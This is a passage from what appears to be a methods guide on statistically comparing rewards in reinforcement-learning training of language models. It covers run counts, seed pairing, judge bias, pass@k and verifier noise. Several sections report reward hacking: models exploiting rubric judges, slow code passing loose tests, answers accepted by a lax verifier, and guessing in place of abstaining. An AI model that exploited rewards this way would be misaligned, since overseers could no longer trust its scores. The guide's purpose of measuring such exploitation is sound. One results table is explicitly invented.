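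With σ = 5 and Δ = 2 points, the formula gives 2 × 7.85 × 25 / 4 = 98.1, so each arm needs 99 runs. With σ = 0.5 and Δ = 1 point, it gives 3.9, or 4 runs per arm. The formula assumes that σ is known. If σ has to be estimated, a t-test would need five or six runs per arm in the second case. Each run in *Spurious Rewards* took 192 GPU-hours. At that rate, the first experiment would use about 38,000 GPU-hours and the second about 2,000.

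| σ | Runs per arm to detect 2 points | Runs per arm to detect 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 4 | 16 |
| 2 points | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 99 | 393 |

Because σ is squared, doubling it quadruples the number of runs needed. Published values of σ range from less than half a point to more than four, so no general recommendation such as "use three seeds" can be right. A team has to measure σ with its own model, training recipe and test.

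Three runs give only a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation between runs. For the Greek experiment, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated a 95% interval for σ of 2.3 to 27.7 points, so detecting a 2-point lead could take from 21 to about 3,000 runs per arm. Five runs narrow the interval to between 0.6 and 2.9 times the estimate. Pooling the arms also helps if they vary by similar amounts. For the fifteen runs by Ma and colleagues, pooled across three methods, the interval is 0.7 to 1.7 times the estimate.

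These calculations use the total variation between measured scores, so σ includes test noise. When most of the variation comes from the test, as it may have for Raoof and colleagues, sampling more answers per task reduces σ and takes much less compute than training again. Only more training runs would help for pass@1 in the study by Cao and colleagues.

The formula also assumes that scores vary roughly symmetrically around their mean. Kirouane and Petrocheilos suspect instead that about one in three of their training runs fails and scores 8 points lower than the rest. If so, two runs with the same recipe would differ by about 8 points 44% of the time, because that is how often exactly one of them would fail (2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.44). This failure rate is a guess from three runs, but individual scores are still worth checking, because a reward may raise the average by making failures rarer without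 improving the successful runs.

### The same seeds in both arms

A team can train both arms with seeds 1, 2 and 3 and compare the runs in pairs. Each pair then sees the training problems in the same order. If some orders are better for both rewards, that part of the variation cancels in the difference:

> variance of (B − A) = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2 × ρ × σ_A × σ_B

The correlation ρ measures how closely the results of runs with the same seed vary together. When the arms have the same σ, pairing multiplies the required number of runs by 1 − ρ. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 99 runs per arm to about 50.

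Fu and colleagues paired their runs in this way. With the smaller model, their method beat GRPO by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points, and the 95% interval for the mean lead is 1.8 to 2.6 points. The two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60, so differences between unrelated runs would have a standard deviation of √(0.46² + 0.60²), or 0.76 points. The paired differences have a standard deviation of only 0.17, which implies a correlation of 0.98 between paired runs. With the larger model, the leads were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points, the correlation was about 0.8, and the 95% interval for the mean lead is 1.5 to 2.9 points. Fu and colleagues say that three seeds don't support strong claims of significance, but the lead would be significant for both models even without the pairing.

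Correlations this high are surprising, because the arms produce different rollouts as soon as the first updates differ. They may be partly luck, since three pairs are too few to estimate a correlation reliably. Cao and colleagues' results show how erratic such estimates are, with a correlation between paired runs of nearly +1 for pass@256 and nearly −1 for pass@1. Pairing therefore made the pass@256 comparison more precise and the pass@1 comparison less precise, although both used the same trained models.

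Sharing seeds has no downside, but analysing the runs as pairs can widen the confidence interval when there are few of them. With three runs per arm, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side for paired runs and 2.8 for unpaired ones, so the paired interval will usually be wider if ρ is close to zero. The team should choose the analysis before seeing the scores, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the lead significant.

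Using the same seed for a single pair of runs does not remove training noise. Cao and colleagues used seed 42 in both arms of their main comparison, but the pass@1 lead disappeared with other seeds.

### When there is compute for only one run

A team that can afford only one run with the new reward can still repeat the baseline. If m baseline runs have a standard deviation of s, the new score differs significantly from their mean when the gap exceeds

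> t × s × √(1 + 1/m)

where t is the 95% value for m − 1 degrees of freedom. This works out at 5.0 standard deviations with three baseline runs, 3.0 with five and 2.4 with ten. With the 0.8 points that Ma and colleagues observed, the new reward would have to lead by 4.0, 2.4 or 1.9 points. The calculation assumes that the new reward produces as much variation as the old one, which may be wrong if it makes training less stable. But the same baseline runs can serve for many later comparisons, as long as the software stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a result that would not reproduce because a software component had changed, although it looked like a problem with the seed.

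The spread between runs also helps identify which reported differences are too small to interpret. Ma and colleagues tested variants of their method that scored between 0.5 and 3.4 points lower than the full version. With a standard deviation of 0.8, two single runs of the same method would differ by up to 2.2 points in 95% of cases. If each variant was run only once, those that lost 3 points or more are clearly worse than the full version, but those that lost 0.5 to 1.4 points may not be.

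Runs are easier to repeat with smaller models. If answers are equally long, a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs roughly a fifth of the compute of one with 7 billion, so a team can train four or five small pairs with the compute for one large pair. Fu and colleagues found similar variation and the same average lead at both sizes. That gives some support for testing on smaller models, but the two models belong to one family, and a reward's effect can differ between models. A team can train a single pair at full size to check at least whether the same reward comes out ahead.

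Another option is to spread the runs over several variants of the experiment. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they needed 11 runs per arm to detect their largest single-run effect with 90% power, but they lacked the resources for that many. They did establish one effect on accuracy, a 6.9-point difference associated with a second phase of training, by comparing 15 separately trained models that also differed in other ways. A permutation test, which reassigns the labels at random and counts how often a gap this large appears, gave a probability of 0.0008. A team comparing two rewards could similarly train a pair of models, one with each reward, on each of several problem sets. The team could then estimate the average effect over those sets, and the differences between the pairs would show how much the effect varies.

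Extra checkpoints from one run can't replace extra runs. Averaging their results smooths out fluctuations from step to step, but they all share the effects of the same chance events early in training.

If the team in the running example can't do any of this, it can make a weaker claim. Verma accepts a single training seed for some measurements, such as a speed-up in text generation, because one model's results on many prompts show how much the speed-up varies. A single seed isn't enough for a 2-point accuracy gain from reinforcement learning, because it doesn't show how much accuracy varies between seeds. Verma applied this rule to earlier work and withdrew a claim, based on one seed, that storing weights in four bits doesn't reduce quality. With one run per reward, the team can report that its model trained with B scored 2 points higher than its model trained with A, and give an interval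 for the test noise. It needs an estimate of σ to claim that reward B itself adds 2 points.

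## Which scores should be reported, and can they be averaged?

A team with enough training runs and test problems still has to decide which score counts. It can't use the rewards themselves, and not only because their scales differ. Suppose the team in the running example puts both rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores both models with each:

| | Model trained with A | Model trained with B |
|---|---|---|
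| Scored with reward A | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Scored with reward B | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Each model scores higher than the other on the reward it was trained to raise, which would probably happen even if both were equally useful. The metric for comparing them has to follow from what the team wants the model to do, even if it resembles one of the rewards. For example, if reward A gives credit only for fully correct answers and reward B adds partial credit, test accuracy is close to reward A, but it is still the right metric for a team that wants correct answers.

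### Overoptimisation

A reward can also stop tracking quality during training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this for learned reward models. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a stand-in for people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, and then trained language models to raise the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept climbing. With reinforcement learning, the large model's score roughly followed this curve:

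> score = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constant α was about the same for reward models of every size, while β, which makes the score turn down, varied with size. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the score peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is 7.4 and returns to zero at 55. With β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when the KL divergence is 20. Two reward models with these values would produce similar scores early on (1.31 and 1.45 at a KL divergence of 4) and very different ones later (0.19 and 1.55 at 49).

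Rubric rewards show the same rise and fall. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model from another company, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. If one judge were stricter by a fixed amount, the two curves would run parallel. They could still diverge if a judge's errors changed as the model changed, so Yang and colleagues also checked which criteria GPT-4o-mini credited wrongly.

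Their main experiment compares three rewards. One uses the full rubric at every step, and the other two leave out a new random selection of about 30% or about 50% of the criteria at each step. Late in training, the full-rubric model was slightly ahead on the training reward, at 98.0% against 97.8% and 97.6%, but under the stronger judge it scored 1 point below the 30% version and 2 points below the 50% version. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) reports a larger reversal between two methods trained on the same GPT-4o-mini scores. Plain GRPO was ahead on those scores, at 0.564 against 0.549, but behind under an independent judge, at 0.271 against 0.317.

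### Judges related to one of the arms

Using a different judge for the test does not help much if it resembles the model that supplied one arm's reward. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language-model judges give higher scores to models that behave like them, even after controlling for accuracy. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favour models fine-tuned on data from a related model. The average bias score was 23.6% when the judge itself had generated the data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when a model from a different series in the same family had. Those experiments involved training data, not rewards, but a judge that supplies rewards could pass on its preferences similarly.

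Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Judging the Judges*, where they trained one base model with five different judges and the same rubrics. One judge, GPT-4o-mini, also graded the final test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini came first with 0.339, and the model trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 0.338. A slight grading bias toward the first model would be enough to decide that order. Liu and colleagues therefore had a model from another family regrade the answers and found similar rankings overall.

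Even a panel of unrelated judges can mislead if it grades with the rubrics used in training. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) compared a trained model with its starting model on medical questions, using judges from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when asked about quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, so longer answers had more chances to score. Each setup had only one training run, but all four runs showed the same conflict.

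For open-ended tasks, a test should use a judge and criteria that neither arm's reward uses. Human ratings of a sample of answers can show whether the judge is accurate.

### What an average hides

Papers often average several benchmarks into a single headline number. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested R1-Distill-1.5B repeatedly on six maths benchmarks:

| Test | Mean score | Standard deviation between sampling seeds | Squared |
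|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 23.04 |
| AIME 2025 | 22.3% | 5.2 | 27.04 |
| AMC 2023 | 71.5% | 3.9 | 15.21 |
| MATH-500 | 84.9% | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Minerva | 30.5% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| OlympiadBench | 52.4% | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Sum | | | 66.54 |

The average score is 48.4%. If a team ran each test once, with independent seeds, the standard deviation of that average would be

> √66.54 / 6 = 1.4 points

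The first three tests have only 100 problems in total, but they account for 98% of the variance (65.29 of the 66.54). Running them ten times and the others three times, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did, reduces the standard deviation of the average to 0.4 points, not counting the error from the choice of problems.

The small tests can also supply most of a gain in the average. On the same six benchmarks, DeepScaleR averages 4.6 points more than R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it was trained from. The two AIME tests, which have only 60 problems in total, account for 59% of that gain. The improvements range from 0.5 points on Minerva to 8.3 on AIME 2024, but a reader who sees only the average might expect about 5 points on every test.

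Averaging the benchmarks gives every benchmark the same weight. The alternative is to give every problem the same weight, and the choice can change the winner:

| | Problems | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 20% | 30% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 80% | 78% |
| Each test counts equally | | 50.0% | 54.0% |
| Each problem counts equally | | 76.6% | 75.3% |

B solves 3 more AIME problems, and A solves 10 more from MATH-500. Weighting the tests equally makes one AIME problem count as much as 17 MATH-500 problems, which suits a team that cares mainly about hard competition problems. Weighting the problems equally gives a more stable average. For R1-Distill-1.5B on the first five tests in the earlier table, it would reduce the standard deviation due to sampling from 1.6 to 0.5 points. But the average then depends mostly on the largest benchmark.

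The published scores include a small reversal of this kind. DeepScaleR leads FastCuRL, another model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, by 0.1 points when each of the six tests counts equally, but FastCuRL leads when each problem counts equally. This is because FastCuRL scores a point higher on OlympiadBench, one of the larger tests. Both gaps are small enough to be noise.

An average is useful if the team chooses the weights in advance and explains the choice. The team should report the individual scores next to the average, with the number of problems and the uncertainty for each.

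### More tests, more chances of a false result

Reporting six separate tests creates a different problem. Suppose two rewards are equally good and the team checks each test at the 5% significance level. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one shows an apparent difference is

> 1 − 0.95^6 = 26%

Six tests with three measures each give 18 comparisons, and the chance of at least one false result rises to 60% if the comparisons are independent. The tests are not independent, because both models take all of them and a run that does well on one tends to do well on others. This usually lowers the chance somewhat, but by an unknown amount.

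The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With six tests, each p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if the rewards were equally good) has to be below 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083. This keeps the risk of any false positive at 5% or less, even if the tests are related. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and can find more real differences. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 6, the next smallest with 0.05 / 5 and so on, stopping at the first one that isn't below its threshold. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.03, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, only the first is significant under Bonferroni, but the second is also significant under Holm's method because 0.009 is below 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. Holm's method then stops at the third, because 0.03 is above 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125.

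With a Bonferroni correction for six tests, a lead has to exceed 2.64 standard errors instead of 1.96, so a team needs about 54% more training runs to keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference. The team can avoid this by naming one primary outcome before training, such as pass@1 on a particular test after 200 steps. It then tests that outcome at the full 5% significance level and treats everything else as secondary evidence.

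Naming the outcome in advance also prevents the team from picking a flattering one afterwards. Verma describes a comparison of methods for stabilising training in which one method had the best validation accuracy at step 40 but came fourth on the highest training reward reached within 100 steps. A different method came first on that measure. A team could have presented either method as the best without seeming dishonest. Verma recommends fixing the metric and the training budget before the runs start, preferring a score on held-out problems, and reporting every metric for every method.

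Neither a correction nor a primary outcome makes up for missing training runs.

### One attempt or many

B's 2-point lead in the running example is a lead in pass@1. With several attempts per problem, the ranking can reverse. Suppose the test has three kinds of problems:

| Problems | Share of test | A's chance per attempt | B's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 90% | 97% |
| Hard | 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
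| Out of reach | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| pass@1 | | 47% | 49% |
| pass@16 | | 66% | 57% |

B is more reliable on the easy problems, but it has nearly stopped solving the hard ones. With 16 attempts, both models solve almost every easy problem, so their scores differ only because of the hard ones. A already leads by 53% to 51% with two attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues made this pattern prominent in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They found that RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but that the base models caught up or overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach. Verma saw the same pattern on a small scale, with pass@1 up by about 2 points and pass@64 down by about 3.

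One reply is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with a 0.1% chance of guessing right on each attempt has a 23% chance of doing so at least once in 256 attempts. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore count an attempt only if its answer is correct and its reasoning is valid, and Tu and colleagues report that RLVR often shows larger gains on this measure. However, the measure requires a judge to check the reasoning, which raises the problems of choosing a judge again.

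Other replies point to training that does seem to widen what a model can solve. Tu and colleagues cite ProRL, a long training run with periodic resets, which gained most where its base model struggled. They also cite work that rewards correct answers more when the model was unlikely to produce them. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss at up to ten attempts, though that is too few to test a claim about hundreds. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR's lead over its base model fell from 4.4 points with one attempt to 2.2 with ten. On AMC 2023, it went from 6.1 points ahead to 1.7 behind.

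Choosing between two rewards does not require settling this dispute. Pass@1 is the relevant score if users will see a single answer. If a program can test many candidates and keep one that works, as in some coding tasks, the relevant score is pass@k, with k set to the planned number of attempts. Plotting pass@k against k takes almost no extra compute, since every point on the curve comes from the same sampled answers.

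### Answer length

Two rewards can produce equally accurate models that need very different amounts of compute to run. *QLPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a clear example, although it changes how GRPO selects rollouts rather than the reward. The method samples 16 rollouts per prompt and trains on 8, keeping roughly the original share of correct answers. It selects three short correct rollouts for every long one, and three long wrong rollouts for every short one. If 8 of the 16 are correct, for instance, it keeps 3 short and 1 long correct answer, and 3 long and 1 short wrong answer. The answers that training makes more probable are therefore mostly short, and those it makes less probable are mostly long.

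Chen and colleagues trained two models with three seeds per method and averaged the results over five benchmarks:

| | GRPO | QLPO |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-7B, accuracy | 68.7% ± 0.5 | 69.0% ± 0.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B, tokens per answer | 9,256 ± 1,076 | 6,753 ± 830 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy | 43.0% ± 0.7 | 43.4% ± 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tokens per answer | 2,095 ± 245 | 1,071 ± 182 |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across training seeds. The accuracy differences of 0.3 and 0.4 points are smaller than these deviations, but answers became 27% and 49% shorter. A paper that reported only accuracy would have missed this difference in length. Sampling more rollouts does not explain it, because GRPO produced slightly longer answers with 16 rollouts than with 8.

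A claim of "no difference in accuracy" needs an interval too. For R1-Distill-7B, three runs per method give a 95% interval for the difference of −0.7 to +1.3 points, so a small loss remains possible. Averaging also hides some changes on individual benchmarks. In the main results for Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy fell by 1.5 points on school-level word problems and rose by 3.0 on OlympiadBench.

A cap on answer length in the test can lower a model's score just because its answers are longer. In the *Judging the Judges* experiments, the model trained by the judge gpt-oss-120b scored 0.322 on HealthBench when answers could run to 8,192 tokens, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. On a 1,000-prompt subset with a cap of about 1,024 tokens, 97% of the trained model's answers hit the cap, and it scored 0.208, compared with 0.266 for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues could have reported this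 reward as helpful or harmful, depending on the cap.

### Abstention and calibration

A reward that gives zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know" does not penalize guessing. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions, gets 42 right and declines the rest. Model B is equally accurate on those 60, but it also answers the other 40 and gets 5 right. B scores higher, 47% to 42%, but makes 53 errors to A's 18.

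Tu and colleagues call accuracy on those questions shared accuracy and report it alongside the number of unanswered questions. On a set of factual questions, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct left 1,136 unanswered, while a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning left 102. Shared accuracy fell from 12.5% to 10.5%. A model of the same size trained with reinforcement learning left 103 unanswered, so the drop in unanswered questions is not specific to reinforcement learning.

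Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the mismatch:

> calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

If a model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 50% right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. Tu and colleagues warn that RLVR tends to make models overconfident, but their own measurements are mixed. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower calibration error than DeepSeek-V3 (0.317 against 0.496) and a higher shared accuracy (34.6% against 27.5%), and it left far fewer questions unanswered. Calibration error and the share of unanswered questions therefore have to be measured for each new reward.

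### Credit for wrong answers

Reward exploitation means scoring well by using flaws in the reward. A test score may not reveal it, because a model can learn mathematics and ways to exploit the reward at the same time. To measure it, Mahmoud and colleagues checked every 25th step for rubric criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit, and calculated the share that all three independent judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the more accurate gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

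The same idea works for checkable tasks. A team can report the share of answers that the training verifier accepts but a stricter check rejects, such as programs that pass the training tests but fail additional ones. The stricter check has to be the same for both arms.

### A minimum standard and its cost

Tu and colleagues combine several of these measurements in a minimum standard for papers that claim gains from RLVR. Such papers must give every model the same sampling budget, plot scores against the number of attempts, and use at least three seeds. They must report abstention rates, shared accuracy and a calibration measure alongside accuracy. If a language model acts as judge, it must grade the same answers under several prompts to show how much the score varies with the prompt. Benchmarks must be checked for contamination, and at least one benchmark must pass.

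Most of this uses answers that a team has to sample anyway, and sampling enough of them takes the most compute. Tu and colleagues spent about 3,500 GPU-hours testing 39 models on six maths benchmarks with 32 answers per problem, an average of 90 per model. At that rate, a comparison of two rewards with three runs each would need roughly 630 GPU-hours to test seven models, the six trained ones and the base model. Training the six would take about 1,150 GPU-hours, at the 192 per run in *Spurious Rewards*.

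The standard was written for comparing a trained model with its base model, and it has gaps when used to compare rewards. Tu and colleagues used their three seeds to test finished models, and the standard doesn't explicitly require repeated training runs. It also calls for many numbers but doesn't require researchers to name a primary one, which makes false positives more likely.

### A filled-in results table

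The table below gives invented results for the running example. Before training, the team chose pass@1 after 200 steps as its primary outcome, measured on 500 problems newer than the base model. It trained three models with each reward and sampled 16 answers per problem. The intervals cover variation between training runs and between sampled answers on these 500 problems. If the choice of problems adds a standard error of 0.4 points, the interval for the primary outcome widens to roughly 0 to 4 points.

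From these results, the team can say that B probably raises pass@1 by about 2 points at equal steps but makes answers 50% longer. It can't call B more efficient, because the lead at equal generated tokens is only 0.5 points and may be due to chance. A team that plans to sample 16 answers and check them should prefer A. The last three rows suggest that some of B's advantage comes with more guessing and more exploitation of the verifier. This is worth examining before anyone adopts B.

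| Outcome | Base model | Reward A | Reward B | B − A (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Primary: pass@1, 200 steps each** | 40.0% | 47.0% | 49.0% | +2.0 (+0.2 to +3.8) |
| Individual training runs | | 46.3, 46.9, 47.8 | 48.3, 48.8, 49.9 | |
| pass@1 at equal generated tokens (A: 300 steps, B: 200) | 40.0% | 48.5% | 49.0% | +0.5 (−1.3 to +2.3) |
| pass@16 | 64.0% | 66.3% | 56.7% | −9.6 (−12.8 to −6.4) |
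| Tokens per answer | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | +2,000 (+1,300 to +2,700) |
| Final answers the test program could read, of those given | 96% | 99% | 99% | 0 (−1 to +1) |
| Problems left unanswered | 8% | 5% | 1% | −4 (−6 to −2) |
| Calibration error | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.22 | +0.07 (+0.03 to +0.11) |
| Answers accepted by the training verifier but rejected by a stricter check | 1% | 1% | 3% | +2 (+1 to +3) |

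## What have experiments that vary the reward found?

Several published experiments come close to changing only the reward, but they differ greatly in how small an effect they could detect. One team repeated its main arms three times at two model sizes, while another reported no scores for its alternative rewards.

### Small tests and large tests for programs

A program can pass every small test and still be too slow to use. Finding duplicates in a list by comparing every pair of entries takes about 5,000 comparisons for 100 entries, but 5 billion for 100,000. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, used this fact to build a series of increasingly strict rewards for solving programming problems:

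> reward = 1 if the program passes every test whose input is shorter than 10^k characters, otherwise 0

The experiments used values of k from 2 to 6, plus a version that includes every test. The program that compares all pairs could earn 1 under the loosest reward and 0 under the strictest.

All runs of a given model started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint and used the same problems and settings. The smaller model had 7 billion parameters and trained for 6,000 steps. The larger had 32 billion and trained for 8,000, at about 11,300 GPU-hours per run. For three of the rewards, the team trained three seeds at each size. The test was LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems published between August 2024 and February 2025, with 10 answers per problem. Every model faced the full set of tests, whatever its training reward. These are the results for the larger model after 6,000 steps, with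 standard deviations across seeds and intervals calculated from them:

| | Inputs under 1,000 characters | All tests | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, pass@1 | 61.7% ± 0.5 | 61.6% ± 0.2 | +0.1 (−1.0 to +1.2) |
| Hard problems: too slow or too much memory | 17.3% ± 1.3 | 8.7% ± 0.9 | +8.6 (+5.9 to +11.3) |
| Hard problems: wrong answer or crash | 37.5% ± 0.7 | 49.0% ± 3.3 | −11.5 (−19.3 to −3.7) |

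(A caption describes the first row as covering only hard problems, but the two kinds of failure leave at most 45.2% and 42.3% of those solved. The first row must therefore include easier problems. On hard problems alone, the looser reward may be about 3 points ahead.)

The looser reward doubled the rate of programs that exceed the time or memory limit. This is a mild form of reward exploitation, because the model is rewarded for programs that don't meet the requirement behind the reward. The effect is far larger than the variation between seeds, and the smaller model showed the same pattern.

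The strict reward applies the same rule as the test, so it is more surprising that it did not raise the overall score. On hard problems, 43.7% of the cases in which a model trained with the loosest reward exceeded a resource limit became wrong answers or crashes under the strictest reward. The stricter reward seems to push the model towards faster algorithms that it can't always implement correctly, which may explain why the score did not rise.

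A slow program may also contain a bug that the time limit hides, which makes it hard to separate slow programs from incorrect ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore reran the failing programs with 100 times the time limit, and 16% to 40% of them passed. For most of the rest, a language model judged whether the program was logically correct. The two checks moved 5% to 32% of these failures into the other category, but the trade-off between slow and incorrect programs remained. With the stronger 32-billion-parameter model, the trade-off appeared only on hard problems, while with the smaller model it also appeared on medium ones.

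### No difference detected, or shown to be equivalent?

The first row of the table is a null result, which means only that the interval includes zero. A very imprecise experiment would produce one too. To show that two rewards are practically equivalent, a team has to name a margin, the largest difference it is willing to ignore, and then show that the true difference is smaller. The standard procedure tests each side of the margin at the 5% level, so it uses a 90% interval:

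> equivalent if the whole 90% interval lies between −margin and +margin

The 90% interval for pass@1 in the table runs from −0.7 to +0.9 points. With a margin of 1 point, that makes the two rewards equivalent for this model on these problems. This conclusion is tentative because Zheng and colleagues didn't name a margin in advance and the interval leaves out the error from the choice of problems. It also applies only to pass@1, because the same models fail in clearly different ways.

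Showing equivalence takes about as many runs as detecting a difference of the same size. If the rewards really are equally good, the number of runs per arm for an 80% chance of success is

> n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ² / margin²

With a standard deviation σ of 1 point between runs and a margin of 1 point, this gives 18 runs per arm. Detecting a true difference of 1 point takes 16 runs per arm.

Khatri and colleagues' test of a length penalty was careful and expensive, but its null result falls far short of this standard. They replaced the standard recipe's forced interruptions, which came at a random point between 10,000 and 12,000 tokens, with a penalty on correct answers longer than 12,000 tokens. Each run used an 8-billion-parameter model and 16,000 GPU-hours. The fitted asymptotes differed by no more than the study's margin of 0.02, or 2 points.

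But the experiment had only one run with the penalty and three with the standard recipe. If the asymptote has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a 95% interval for the difference extends about 5 points on either side, because three runs give a poor estimate of the variation. The experiment found no benefit from the penalty, but it couldn't rule out a gain or loss of several points.

The experiment also removed the interruptions when it added the penalty. Interruptions are not part of the reward, so the result compares two ways of controlling length. If the penalty improved results by 2 points and removing the interruptions lowered them by 2 points, the penalty would appear to have no effect. If most answers finish before 10,000 tokens, neither method affects them, so any difference between the arms is likely to be small.

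Other null results are reported without numbers. One is in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to reason before predicting the next token of a maths text. The base model, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, already reasons at length. The main run lasted 1,000 steps, with 256 contexts and 8 rollouts for each. A prediction scored 1 if it matched the text exactly up to the end of a token.

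They also tried three other rewards. The first checked only the first token, so if the text continued "size and", the prediction "size but" would score 1 instead of 0. The second gave a wrong prediction partial credit equal to the probability the model assigned to it. This could reinforce confident mistakes. For example, if all four predictions in a group are wrong and have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, GRPO gives the first an advantage of +1.73. The third avoided this by allowing partial credit only when at least one rollout in the group was right.

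Dong and colleagues describe the results as generally comparable and conclude that their method is fairly robust to changes in the reward. But they give no scores, training lengths or numbers of runs for the alternative rewards. Their main model beat its base model's ordinary next-token prediction by only 3.3 to 4.1 points, depending on difficulty. A difference of 2 points between rewards would be about half of that advantage, and readers can't tell whether the results differed by that much.

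### Random errors in the verifier

Verifier errors are convenient for studying rewards because an experimenter can add them in known amounts. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) trained the pretrained model OLMo-2 1B on school-level maths problems from GSM8K. One reward was correct, another reversed 10% of the verdicts at random, and a third checked only the format. Every arm ran for 80 steps, with 32 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question. The final test scored every arm with the correct verifier on 1,319 new questions.

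| Training reward | Score by seed | Difference from correct reward (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.3% | |
| Correct | 44.4% | |
| 10% of verdicts reversed | 42.1%, 45.9% | −0.4 (−14 to +13) |
| Format only | 26.0%, 22.5% | −20.2 (−34 to −7) |

The intervals use a standard deviation of 2.6 points, pooled from the two arms that have two seeds each. The format reward is clearly worse, even with so few runs. Hou concludes that a 10% error rate causes no measurable loss, which is true, but the data are also compatible with losing half of the 26-point gain. At this level of variation, showing equivalence within 2 points would take 29 runs per arm.

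An early mistake in the same study shows why the final test must not use the training reward. Hou initially scored each arm's validation answers with that arm's own reward. The format-only models then appeared to have almost 100% accuracy at every step, because their score was the share of well-formatted answers.

With 30% of verdicts reversed, the two runs scored 48.1% and 50.1% after 60 steps, against 51.7% for the correct reward. Hou reports this as keeping 61% and 83% of the correct reward's gain. These percentages differ by 22 points, while the scores differ by only 2, because the gain was only 9.4 points in this comparison. This comparison used a different set of questions and always chose the model's most likely token, which raised the score before training to 42.3%.

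Hou also offers an explanation for why random errors do so little harm. If the verifier reverses a verdict with probability ε, then

> expected reward = ε + (1 − 2ε) × correctness

where correctness is 1 or 0. With ε = 0.1, a correct answer earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1, so the gap shrinks from 1 to 0.8. Hou argues that GRPO cancels this exactly when it subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation. The subtraction does cancel the constant ε, but the division doesn't restore the gap, because the algorithm divides by the spread of the actual rewards, which are still zeros and ones. If half of a large group is correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 with or without errors, and the average advantage of a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.8. The Adam optimiser may compensate for some of this loss.

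Verifier errors can also create an update from a group of eight wrong answers, which would normally produce none. With a 10% error rate, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of them is 1 − 0.9^8 = 57%. If it accepts exactly one, that answer gets an advantage of +2.65. These updates push in random directions and partly cancel over many steps.

Verifier errors do not average out in this way when the verifier picks the best of several finished answers. When Hou chose among 32 answers from the untrained model, a perfect verifier raised accuracy from 20.9% to 77.2%, but one with 10% errors reached only 53.1%. How well a verifier chooses answers is therefore a poor guide to how well it works as a training reward.

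Other experiments suggest that random errors do lower scores. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in Plesner's experiments on code, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This drop is well inside the interval for Hou's 10% arm. Reversing up to 15% of verdicts in whole groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of the error-free run, probably because most groups then contained no errors.

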